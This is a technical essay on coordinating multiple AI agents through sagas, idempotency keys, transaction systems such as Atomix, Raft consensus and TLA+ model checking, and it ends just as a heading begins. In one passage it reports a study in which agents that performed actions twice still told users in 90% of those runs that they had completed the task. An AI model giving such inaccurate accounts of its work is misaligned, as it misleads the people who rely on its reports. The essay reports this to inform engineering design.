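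The second agent's mistake came from a dirty read, which sagas permit. Garcia-Molina and Salem state that a saga may see the partial results of other sagas. When the system reverses a step, it also doesn't have to reverse other work that relied on that step. The longer an agent reasons between steps, the more time other agents have to act on a booking that may be cancelled.

Recording unfinished work where others can see it reduces the harm. In an example from the 1987 paper, a program withdraws money in one step and deposits it elsewhere two steps later. If the program keeps the amount in a local variable, an audit between the withdrawal and the deposit finds money missing. If it records the amount in the database as funds in transit, the audit can count it. An agent's context, like a local variable, is hidden from others. If the trip agent had marked the room as held for an unconfirmed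 trip, the second agent could have waited or asked.

Some services offer such a hold. Restate, which makes software for running multi-step workflows, describes services in which a client first reserves and then confirms or cancels. The trip agent could reserve both the room and the flight before confirming either. But an unconfirmed reservation usually lapses after a timeout, so a slow agent may lose it, just as it may lose a lease.

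Compensation is often imperfect. Cancelling a room booking may incur a fee, the best remedy for a mistaken letter may be a second letter that explains the first, and a missile cannot be recalled after launch. A compensation can also fail because of a bug, and the saga can then neither finish nor stop. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest trying an alternative compensation or asking a programmer to repair the faulty one. The saga holds no locks during the repair, so other work can continue.

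The system can avoid compensation by retrying the missing steps until they succeed. This works for a bank adding interest to its accounts, but not for booking a seat on a full flight, because retrying doesn't make a seat available.

In a conventional saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensations in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so somebody has to supply a compensation for every tool it might use. As the agent acts, the system must also record which compensations apply, because the agent may crash or lose track of what it has done.

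### Retries that act twice

If the hotel's reply never arrives, the trip agent doesn't have the booking number it needs to cancel. The request may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be on its way. If the agent tries again, it may book two rooms.

An idempotency key prevents this. The client chooses a label for the action and sends it with every attempt. The server stores the label with the outcome, and when the same label arrives again, it returns the stored outcome without repeating the action. In the refund example, an agent could then safely repeat "add 50" after a timeout.

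*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether agents need keys if they can check what happened before they retry. It covered 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When a write had taken effect but the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

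Li also proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose a request times out. It may be lost, or it may still take effect after a long delay. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as it would for a lost one. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a delayed one, and if the original arrives after that, the action happens twice. An agent that never retries avoids duplicates but leaves the work undone when a request is lost.

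Waiting before the check works only if the agent can wait longer than the longest possible delay. In tests with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour was less effective than using idempotency keys. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software attached the keys automatically, agents performed every action exactly once in 99% of runs.

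In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) give another reason to let software choose the key. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an invalid one. The model reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

The software still needs a good rule for making keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. With this rule, two agents that pay the same invoice have different keys, so the supplier gets paid twice. An agent also produces a new key if it rewords an email before resending it or retries in the next time window. A key based on the purpose, such as "refund for order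 1182", avoids these faults, but it would also block a second refund that the customer was owed.

Servers don't keep idempotency keys forever. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the draft internet standard for these keys lets each server set how long it keeps them. If a server deletes keys after 24 hours, and an agent waits from Friday to Monday for a manager's approval before retrying a payment, the server will process the retry as a new payment.

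Some interfaces also leave the key optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a key in its web interface but not in its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

### Atomix

An idempotency key stops an action from happening twice, but it can't stop one that shouldn't happen at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds back irreversible actions until their transaction is ready to commit. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that declares what the tool reads and changes and the class of its effect.

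| Class | Example | Before commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | hotel reservation | Atomix runs it at once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | local file write | Atomix holds it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | email | Atomix holds it and tells the agent it is queued | Atomix discards it |

In the travel booking, Atomix would reserve the hotel immediately but hold the itinerary email. If the flight failed, it would cancel the hotel and discard the email.

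Before a transaction can commit in Atomix, the software that runs the agents has to seal it. Sealing fixes the transaction's footprint, the list of everything it has read or may change. If a tool later tries to add to that list, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without a fixed footprint, Atomix could not determine which other transactions the transaction had to wait for.

Each transaction has a number *e* that gives its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a marker called a frontier. The frontier may rise to *e* only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction can commit when

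frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every *r* in its footprint.

Atomix then checks whether anything the transaction read has changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and tries again.

Suppose agent A, with number 7, has to cancel an order, while agent B, with number 8, has to change its delivery address and email the customer:

1. B reads the order, changes the address and queues the email. The order's frontier is still at 7, so B has to wait.
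2. A cancels the order and commits, and the frontier rises to 8.
3. B's turn has come, but the order has changed since B read it. Atomix reverses the new address, discards the email and starts B again.
4. B finds that the order no longer exists, and the customer never receives a message about its delivery.

A slow agent with a low number delays every later agent that needs the same resource. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend that a transaction cover one phase of an agent's work rather than an entire long workflow.

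Outsiders can still see reversible actions before a transaction commits. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix protects the transactions inside it from dirty reads, but their pseudocode doesn't fully show how. The pseudocode raises a resource's version only when a transaction commits. In the travel example, the trip agent's transaction aborts, so the hotel's version stays the same. The check for outdated reads would therefore not reveal that the second agent had relied on a cancelled reservation.

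### How Atomix performed in tests

Mohammadi and colleagues tested contention by having agents act on the same retail order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. They ran each method 100 times with four agents. A violation means two conflicting changes both committed. The last column comes from a separate test in which every agent had its own order.

| Method | Violations per run | Average wait, same order | Average wait, separate orders |
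|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Optimistic check | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call barely helped, for the same reason as in the refund example. The workflow lock was safe but made agents wait even when their work didn't overlap. Optimistic checks were as safe as Atomix but rejected outdated writes. The number of rejections is unclear because the paper's text reports 3,000 in 100 runs, while a note to its results gives 3 per run.

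The zeros for Atomix understate its overhead, because the table leaves out the work it repeats when it restarts transactions that have read outdated data. The planning pauses were simulated and short. In another test, which added faults and a real call to GPT-4o mini lasting about 0.7 seconds, agents waited 0.6 seconds per run under Atomix and 1.7 seconds under a workflow lock. None of these tests included agents that reason for minutes.

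A second experiment measured whether transactions that later aborted had already sent emails. It tested each method 100 times with each of five causes of failure: a tool error, a timeout, an outdated read, a veto before commit, and the choice of a different plan.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
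| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything. The saga's 80% reflects the causes tested and isn't a natural failure rate. The saga never sent the email for the veto, but it sent it every time for the other four causes, because a compensation can only begin after the email has gone.

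Two older methods also leaked nothing. One of them, try-confirm-cancel, gives every tool a trial step and a separate confirmation. It needed about 50 lines of code per tool, the other method about 30, and Atomix 17. Holding the email therefore prevents the leak, and Atomix mainly makes that easier to set up.

The protection depends on the adapter. If a developer marks email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately, which is how 300 emails were sent that should not have been. Another test varied the declarations of what each tool touches. Declarations that were too narrow caused 66 violations in 200 trials, while overly broad ones caused none but can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily. Broad declarations are therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure.

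Holding an action also delays its result, and the agent learns only that the action is queued. If the next step needs the receipt number from a payment, the agent has to commit the payment first and continue in a new transaction.

Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. Suppose a transaction pays a supplier and emails a confirmation. Atomix releases one action after the other, so the payment may succeed and the email then fail permanently. Atomix then stops and reports what it has already released. Only services that can commit jointly could prevent this.

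### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call a fault like the one behind the DynamoDB outage "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents. For example, an agent may see that an invoice is unpaid and pay it in a later tool call, after another agent has already paid it.

The paper's benchmark has 66 tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and fused tools together cut the share of runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%. Fused tools combine the check and the action in a single call.

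A fused tool, which might be called `pay_if_unpaid`, closes the gap between checking and paying only if the payment service does both in one operation. If the tool sends two separate requests, it only shortens the gap from the seconds an agent spends reasoning to milliseconds.

A system can also change in the middle of a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate web browsers. If the page changes after an agent looks at it and decides where to click, but before the click lands, the click may press a different button.

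### When evidence, policy or permission changes

The purchasing agent that He and Yu describe relies partly on conditions outside the database, such as a manager's approval. If the manager withdraws approval while the agent is reasoning, the agent's database account can still write the order.

He and Yu call their strict guarantee cognitive serializability. As in ordinary serializability, the database writes must fit some serial order. For each write, everything the agent relied on must also still be true at a single moment and remain true until the write is permanent.

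Even the more permissive version of their system, which accepts harmless changes, has to judge all the current values together. Suppose an agent wants to order 60 units when 20 are already on order and the limit is 100. If the number on order rises to 40, the new total is exactly 100, which is allowed. If the limit falls to 80 instead, the total is 80, which is also allowed. If both change, the total is 100 and the limit is 80. Two separate checks, each using an old value for the other figure, would approve the order. (He and Yu's own example raises the number on order to 45, which would break the original limit by itself.)

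How the system keeps a condition from changing depends on where the condition is stored. If the spending policy is in the same database as the order, the transaction can lock the policy. If the manager's approval is in a separate system, that system could reserve the approval for this order and block its withdrawal until the order is permanent. A reservation that expires at a set time is not enough, because the write may take longer than expected. If the condition can't be kept from changing, the system rejects the order.

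These reservations can get stuck if the approval system never learns whether the order went through. It can't safely release the approval, because the order might still commit. He and Yu would keep the reservation until there is proof either way, however long that takes.

### Cordon and SagaLLM

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also rechecks policy and permission before it commits a task. It keeps file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in an outbox. Its main addition is a record of how each result led to the next. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and prepares a message to a chat channel. Each step looks routine, but the record shows that the message derives from a secret. Cordon can block the message even if the password no longer appears in it word for word.

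Cordon stopped all 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action in time. Checks based on existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, stopped 14. These workflows tested whether an agent's own steps combined into something harmful, not whether agents interfered with one another.

After a crash, Cordon does not resend a message it may already have sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. It records the uncertain case for review instead, so a message may remain unsent but should not go out twice.

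*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) is closer to the original saga. It gives each operation a compensation and adds a graph of which operations depend on which. If an airline cancels a flight when the hotel is already booked, an agent with a long context may forget that the two are connected and leave the hotel booked. SagaLLM follows the graph from the flight to the hotel and cancels the booking. Separate agents with short contexts check the plan at important points, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to find its own errors.

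SagaLLM relaxes isolation, as sagas do, so it could cancel the trip agent's room correctly and still leave the other traveller in the more expensive hotel.

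## Agreeing on one order through consensus

The locks and version checks described so far rely on one machine to enforce them. If it fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Operators therefore keep copies of important stores on several machines, but the copies can disagree. If agent A gets the lock from one copy and agent B gets it from another, both can change the balance, and the refund disappears again.

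Consensus is a protocol by which several machines settle on one value or one order despite failures. Usually they agree on a log, a numbered list of commands. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) explains that servers which carry out the same commands in the same order end in the same state, as long as each command always has the same effect. A database or a table of locks meets that condition, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the log has to contain the write an agent decided on rather than the request that led to it.

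### How Raft works

Ongaro and Ousterhout designed their protocol, Raft, to be easier to understand than Paxos, on which most earlier systems were based. It works as follows:

1. Time consists of numbered terms. Each term starts with an election and has at most one leader. The other servers are followers.
2. The leader regularly sends messages to show that it is running. A follower that hears nothing for a random period, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
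3. Each server votes once per term, for the first candidate that asks, but refuses a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. To win, a candidate needs votes from a majority of all the servers, including any that have failed.
4. The leader adds each new command to its log and sends it to the followers.
5. When a majority of the servers have stored the command, it is committed. The leader then carries it out and replies to the client.
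6. If a follower's log differs from the leader's, the leader finds the last entry they share and replaces everything after it.

Any two majorities of five servers share at least one server, so two candidates can't both win the same term. The overlap also ensures that a new leader has every committed command, because for each one, at least one server that voted for the leader had stored the command and would have refused to vote for a candidate without it. As a precaution, a new Raft leader doesn't treat a command from an earlier term as committed just because a majority have stored it. It first commits a command from its own term, which also commits everything before it.

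Suppose five servers, S1 to S5, run a lock service, and S1 is the leader in term 1.

| Event | Servers running | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A requests the account lock | 5 | S1, S2 and S3 store the grant, so A gets the lock |
| S1 fails | 4 | S4 stands in term 2, but S2 and S3 refuse because its log lacks the grant; S2 wins term 3 |
| Agent B requests the same lock | 4 | S2's log shows that A holds it, so B waits |
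| S3 fails | 3 | S2, S4 and S5 are still a majority of five, so the service continues |
| S5 fails | 2 | S2 can't commit anything, so no agent can get or release a lock |
| S1 restarts | 3 | The service resumes with its records intact |

After the third failure, S2 and S4 still have all the data, but they can't tell whether the other three servers have crashed or are just unreachable. If a network fault had cut S2 and S4 off from the other three, those three could have elected a leader and started granting locks.

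All this takes little time. A command needs one exchange of messages between the leader and a majority, which Ongaro and Ousterhout expect to take 0.5 to 20 milliseconds. When they repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group, adding 5 milliseconds of randomness to how long servers waited before starting an election brought the median interruption down to 287 milliseconds. Without randomness, elections took more than 10 seconds because several servers kept running for leader at the same time and splitting the vote. The dining philosophers had a similar problem when they all reached for the fork on the same side.

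An agent does its reasoning before it sends a command, so the servers never wait for this reasoning while they are agreeing. Long reasoning greatly increases the time lost to locks and retries, but it doesn't slow consensus inside a store.

### What no protocol can guarantee

A well-known theorem also depends on the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered two or more processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to settle on one value. The network eventually delivers every message, but a message can take arbitrarily long. The processes are deterministic and may run at any speed. They have no synchronised clocks and can't detect that another process has stopped. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee all three of the following:

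- Two processes never decide on different values.
- Both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes.
- Some process eventually decides, in every run where at most one process stops.

The proof first shows that the starting values can't always determine the outcome. If they did, some sets of starting values would lead to 0 and others to 1. Turning a set that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, one process at a time, would at some point flip the outcome by changing a single process's value. But if that process stopped before sending anything, the others couldn't tell the two cases apart and would have to decide the same way in both. So either outcome is possible from at least one starting position. Fischer and colleagues then show that the network can always deliver the next waiting message, perhaps after some others, in a way that keeps both outcomes possible. An unlucky order can therefore deliver every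 message without any process ever deciding.

The theorem doesn't say how often this happens, and Fischer and colleagues state that it does not rule out practical solutions. They suggest making assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1. Raft does the former. Delays can never make it commit conflicting commands, but they can stop it from making progress. To keep a steady leader, Raft needs

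time to exchange messages ≪ election timeout ≪ average time between failures.

In Raft, servers typically take up to 20 milliseconds to exchange messages, wait up to 500 milliseconds to hear from a leader before starting an election, and run for several months between failures. If exchanging messages took longer than the election timeout, servers could keep starting new elections before any of them had won the previous one.

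Agents would be poorly suited to such a group. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend a timeout about ten times as long as a message exchange. The median model step took 4.9 seconds in the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed. A group of agents would therefore need a timeout of about 50 seconds, and even that would be too short for many steps.

### Split-brain

In a split-brain fault, two parties both act as leader. Suppose a network fault cuts off S1, the leader in term 1, and S2 from the other three servers. S3 wins an election in term 2, but S1 isn't notified and continues as leader. S1 can't commit anything because it can reach only two of the five servers, counting itself. It could still give an outdated answer to a question such as "who holds this lock?" unless it first confirmed with a majority that it was still the leader. When the connection returns, S1 receives the higher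 term number and becomes a follower, and S3's log replaces S1's uncommitted commands. The term number does the same job as a fencing token.

Changing the number of servers can produce two leaders in the same term. Suppose operators expand a group from three servers to five, and the servers switch to the new list at different times. Two of the original servers, still using the old list, are a majority of three, while the third original server and the two new ones, using the new list, are a majority of five. Each side could elect its own leader and commit conflicting commands. Raft therefore has an intermediate stage in which every decision needs a majority from each list.

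Agent systems can have the same fault. If a manager agent stalls and the framework starts a replacement, the original may resume, and both will then assign tasks. Messages between them may arrive too late to prevent this. A safer design records the current manager in a shared store, gives each new manager a new fencing token, and has the software around the workers refuse any assignment with an older token.

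A system also has to protect the information that its checks depend on. In *S-Bus*, the leading server sends the other servers a log of what each agent has read, but doesn't wait for them to confirm receipt. The system's guarantee held through all 30 leader failures in one test. However, a failure during a window of about 5 milliseconds could still lose the latest entries, and the new leader might then accept a write based on an outdated read.

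### Language models that agree by conversation

Researchers also use the word "consensus" for language models that exchange messages until they give the same answer. This process has little in common with Raft, because the models judge case by case whether to change their answers, while Raft servers vote by a fixed rule whose consequences Raft's designers could prove.

AI agents can fail to agree even when any answer will do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent was given a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. No agent was malicious or had a reason to prefer any number, but only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Most of the failed runs reached the round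 limit without agreement.

Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. A simple program that adopted the smallest number would have succeeded every time, because every agent received every number.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added a fixed rule of this kind. Fifteen agents running a small Llama model played a similar game while malicious agents tried to keep them from agreeing. Software removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, and agreement rose to about 100%. The filter helped even without malicious agents, raising the rate from 60% to 100% in sets of ten runs. But the malicious agents were told to propose extreme values, which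 the filter removes, so subtler attacks might have succeeded.

Raft does not protect against malicious members, because it assumes that servers fail only by stopping. Anand and Pappas cite a classical result that a group needs at least 3*B* + 1 members to guarantee agreement when *B* of them may behave arbitrarily. A group of five can therefore tolerate only one such member, although a Raft group of the same size can tolerate two stopped servers.

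Agents running newer models agree more often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue. They earned a reward only if all 36 matched, but half would earn more from red and half from blue. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Across six older open models, the agents agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (8%), while agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 (72%).

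Most of ChatGPT's failures came in a network of nine groups of four, joined by single links. ChatGPT agents agreed in this network in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages, and in none of 30 when they couldn't. An agent whose neighbours have all chosen red has little reason to change, even if most of the network is blue. A Raft candidate can't mistake local agreement for a majority, because it needs votes from a majority of the full list of servers, not just those it can reach.

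Irrelevant information can also make it harder for agents to agree. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader, who needed at least 75% of the votes. In some runs, the prompts labeled every agent with a model family. Agents then tended to agree with others that had the same label, even when the researchers had shuffled the labels, whereas a candidate's name makes no difference in Raft. Across the study's cooperative tasks, showing the true labels reduced the success rate from 96% to 81% and increased token use by 55%.

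### The consensus failures in Silo-Bench

Agreement is harder when only one answer is right and no agent has all the data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) ran 1,620 experiments in which 2 to 100 agents each held part of the input to a problem, such as sorting a list. The best of three open models had a success rate of 36.9%.

Of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed for causes, 29.9% ended in "consensus failure", meaning that the agents submitted more than one answer. In one run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum; 86 answered 146, and the rest gave 11 other values between them. A majority vote would have ended the disagreement, but it couldn't have established that 146 was correct.

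Yang and colleagues treat these as concurrency failures. They add the 37.2% of runs in which an agent submitted its answer too early to this group, and attribute 67.1% of failures to the two causes together. But this total counts 67 runs twice because they had both faults, and the percentages are shares of all the analysed runs, not just the failed ones. The published counts imply about 301 runs, of which 148 failed. At least one of the two faults occurred in 135 runs, or 45% of the total and up to about nine in ten of the failures.

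The corrected share of failures is higher than the one Yang and colleagues give, but it doesn't measure races. The agents worked in rounds, and their input data never changed. In two of the three versions of the test, they communicated only by messages, so they couldn't overwrite one another's work. The third used a shared file store that kept the last write to each file, which could have caused lost updates, but the failure categories don't include these. An agent that answers before hearing from enough others has a coordination problem, but it would have the same problem if the agents always acted in the same order.

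### Agreed order and correct results

Consensus doesn't prevent writes based on outdated reads. In the refund example, Raft could record "set the balance to 150" and then "set the balance to 80". All five servers would carry out both commands in that order and agree on a balance of 80, and the refund would be missing from every copy. To prevent this, the second command has to include the version check, as in "set the balance to 80 if the version is still 7". Every server then rejects it because all five have reached version 8.

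The canary deployment would have failed in the same way. Kubernetes normally keeps its records in etcd, a store that runs Raft. Even with five healthy copies of those records, the cluster would have accepted both agents' writes and stored the faulty image on all five.

Agents can also agree on a value that is false. Gao (2026) scored agreement and accuracy separately in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*. Groups of agents running GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 models estimated how many workers a business needed, and each agent had a fact that the others lacked. In one task, two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another was that a contract had been cancelled.

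| Result of the contract task, out of 240 runs each | Agents shared only numbers | Agents also shared explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a right answer | 1 | 92 |
| Agreed on a wrong answer | 37 | 8 |
| Disagreed, but the median was right | 1 | 72 |
| Disagreed, and the median was wrong | 201 | 68 |

The table shows that agreement is a poor test of accuracy. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its members' estimates for each role differed by at most one worker. A system that accepted results when the agents agreed and discarded them otherwise would have accepted all 45 wrong answers they agreed on, and discarded 72 correct medians from the groups that shared explanations. Gao never told the agents to agree, so the table doesn't show how often they could have agreed.

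Voting on a leader's proposal has a similar weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a majority can accept a poor proposal even when another agent has a better answer. In the paper's system, evaluator agents score the answers, and software combines the scores in a way that tolerates a dishonest minority of evaluators.

### When agents need consensus

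Most groups of agents already share a single database, Git server or lock service, which puts their writes in order. They need consensus only if that service has to keep working after it loses a machine, and even then the consensus protocol can run inside the service. ZooKeeper and Chubby, both mentioned by Ongaro and Ousterhout, work this way. An agent sends an ordinary request and doesn't take part in the protocol. Agents that only add findings to a log, in any order, may not need an agreed order.

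Agents seldom need to reach consensus among themselves. When they have to decide who takes a task, any choice will do, and a store can make it in milliseconds. Discussion can help them design a module because it may bring out facts that only one agent had, as the explanations did in Gao's experiment. Software can then apply a fixed rule to their proposals, such as a majority vote or a choice by one designated agent, and record the result. Agents from different organisations are an exception if they have no store they all trust. They would need a protocol that tolerates dishonest members, and the software around the agents should run it, since the models have proved unreliable at much simpler forms of agreement.

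## Checking coordination protocols by model checking

Locks, version checks and consensus all rely on protocols, and a protocol can contain a mistake that matters only in a rare interleaving of the agents' steps. Tests are poor at finding such mistakes because each run tries only one interleaving. Two agents that take three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, three such agents in 1,680, and three agents with ten steps each in about 5.6 trillion. (In general, *n* agents with *k* steps each have (*nk*)! / (*k*!)^*n* interleavings.) If only one of the 1,680 went wrong and each run picked an interleaving at random, a thousand runs would still have a 55% chance of missing it, and real runs tend to repeat the same few.

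Given a description of a protocol and a rule it must follow, a model checker searches every state the protocol can reach for one that breaks the rule. This is much quicker than trying every interleaving, because many interleavings pass through the same states. Three agents that each take ten steps can interleave in 5.6 trillion ways, but if a state records only how many steps each agent has completed, there are only 11³ = 1,331 states.

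### A counter and two agents

Suppose two agents each have to add one to a counter that starts at 0. Each agent reads the counter in one step and writes the new value in another. The description below is close to TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport developed for this purpose. Each action has a condition for when it can happen and an effect.

```
Start:     counter = 0
           for each agent a: step[a] = "read", copy[a] = 0

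Read(a):   when step[a] = "read"
             copy[a] := counter
             step[a] := "write"

Write(a):  when step[a] = "write"
             counter := copy[a] + 1
             step[a] := "done"

Rule:      if both agents are done, counter = 2
```

The checker begins with the starting state, applies every action whose condition holds, and does the same with each new state it finds. This model has six interleavings and 13 reachable states. Four of the interleavings lose an update, and the checker returns one of them as a counterexample:

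| Action | Counter | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are done and the counter is 1, which breaks the rule. To fix this, the designer can add a version number that starts at 0, and let an agent retry when its reading is out of date:

```
Read(a):   as before, and seen[a] := version

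Write(a):  when step[a] = "write" and seen[a] = version
             as before, and version := version + 1

Retry(a):  when step[a] = "write" and seen[a] ≠ version
             step[a] := "read"
```

Every run now ends with a counter of 2. The final state with a counter of 1 is no longer reachable, which leaves the model with 12 reachable states. If both agents read 0 and A writes first, B can only retry. The retry returns the model to a state the search has already visited, in which A has finished and B has not read yet.

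As with any version check, `Write` has to compare the versions and change the counter in a single step. But a model must not combine steps that are separate in the real system. If the first model had combined reading and writing into one action, the checker would have found no error, because no other agent could have acted between the two.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified model of the DynamoDB outage from AWS's public account and some assumptions. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes how ChatGPT then translated the model into TLA+. The translation at first treated an Enactor's whole job as one action, so no race could occur. Splitting the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up old plans exposed the race, and the checker returned much the same sequence of events as AWS had described.

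Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a later talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, describes three Enactors that used locks. The TLA+ model has two Enactors and no locks, but it still reproduces the central fault. A model can therefore leave out a lot of detail as long as it keeps the points where another process can intervene, which for an agent are between its tool calls.

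### Safety and liveness

The rule about the counter is a safety property, meaning it forbids something bad. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by AWS engineers, gives the example of a storage system that must never lose committed data (safety) and must eventually respond to every request (liveness).

Protocols need both safety and liveness properties. A server that rejected every write would satisfy the rule about the counter, because the agents would never finish. Deadlock is a safety violation, since the checker can report a state in which no agent can act. Livelock has no such state, so the checker has to report an endless run, usually as a loop.

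In the model with version checks, both agents finish as long as neither stops for good, and B retries at most once. But if A kept adding to the counter, B might retry forever, because A could always write between B's read and B's write. Such a long run of retries is much less likely for an ordinary program than for an agent that reasons for minutes between its read and its write. *S-Bus* limits the number of retries, which prevents an endless loop but means an agent can give up without saving its work.

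Liveness usually depends on assumptions about timing. *μACP* (2026), which presents a language for messages between agents, used a model checker to confirm that messages to working agents eventually arrive. The result assumes partial synchrony, which roughly means that message delays eventually stay within some limit.

### How to model a language model

A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, so running it once in each state would not show everything it might do. Protocol models therefore usually let the agent choose any permitted action at any time. In the counter example, `counter := copy[a] + 1` becomes `counter := any value`.

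The rule also has to change, because no protocol can guarantee a total of 2 if agents may write any value. A suitable rule is that a write takes effect only if the counter has not changed since the agent last read it. The version check satisfies this rule whatever value the agent writes, so the result still holds if somebody replaces the language model or rewrites the prompt.

The result also holds when an agent reasons for a long time between a read and a write. The protocol model has no clock, and the checker already tries everything the other agents could do in that gap, however long it lasts. Longer gaps make retries more frequent, but the checker doesn't measure frequency, so it reports a fault that happens once in a million runs the same way as one that happens in half of them.

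Some researchers make stronger assumptions about the agent. Khan's models assume that the same readings always lead to the same output. This is true in software that records a language model's answers and replays them after a crash, but not in general. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that queries a particular language model for an action in each state and explores only those actions. This keeps the search small, but the result applies only to that language model and prompt. The tool also assumes that each choice depends only on the current state, whereas an agent normally relies on a long context.

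Another approach is to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one state to another. ProbGuard, described in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), learns these probabilities from recorded runs and warns when the agent may reach an unsafe state. The warnings can help an operator decide when to intervene, but the probabilities may change with a new model or task.

### The evidence for S-Bus

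Of the agent systems discussed so far, *S-Bus* has the most detailed machine-checked evidence. Its server rejects writes based on outdated reads. Its author described the protocol in TLA+ and ran the model checker TLC on it with three agents and three shared texts. TLC checked all 20,763,484 distinct states and found no violation.

A full search with four agents was not feasible. A four-agent run with lower limits on version numbers and retries covered 2,811,301 states, also without a violation. This was fewer states than the three-agent search covered, because the lower limits removed more states than the fourth agent added.

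A separate proof covers any number of agents. TLAPS, a program that checks proofs written in TLA+, accepted all 687 of its steps. The proof establishes two things:

- The log of what an agent has read never contains a version newer than the one in the store.
- The server accepts a write only if the other texts in the agent's log are still at the versions it recorded.

The proof relies on one unproved assumption: if a function gives every member of a set *S* a value in a set *T*, it belongs to the set of functions from *S* to *T*. Mathematicians would regard this as obvious, but the standard library did not include it, and attempts to derive it with the proof tool failed. This is probably the least worrying gap in the evidence.

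A more serious gap is that no proof shows that the server's Rust code follows the protocol. A third set of proofs, in the language Dafny, uses data types that resemble those in the code, but it is still separate from the code. If a programmer had put the version check in the wrong place, all the proofs would still pass. The evidence that the code follows the protocol comes from tests, including the one with 427,308 rejected writes. *S-Bus* notes that an earlier project, IronFleet, proved that a distributed system's code followed its protocol, but that standard industry practice does not include such a proof.

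The results also depend on conditions outside the protocol. Requests on a connection must arrive in order, which HTTP/2 doesn't ensure, and agents must not send false version numbers. A model with three servers assumes that Raft is correct, and it includes by design the short window in which a leader's failure can lose the record of a recent read.

### Experience at AWS

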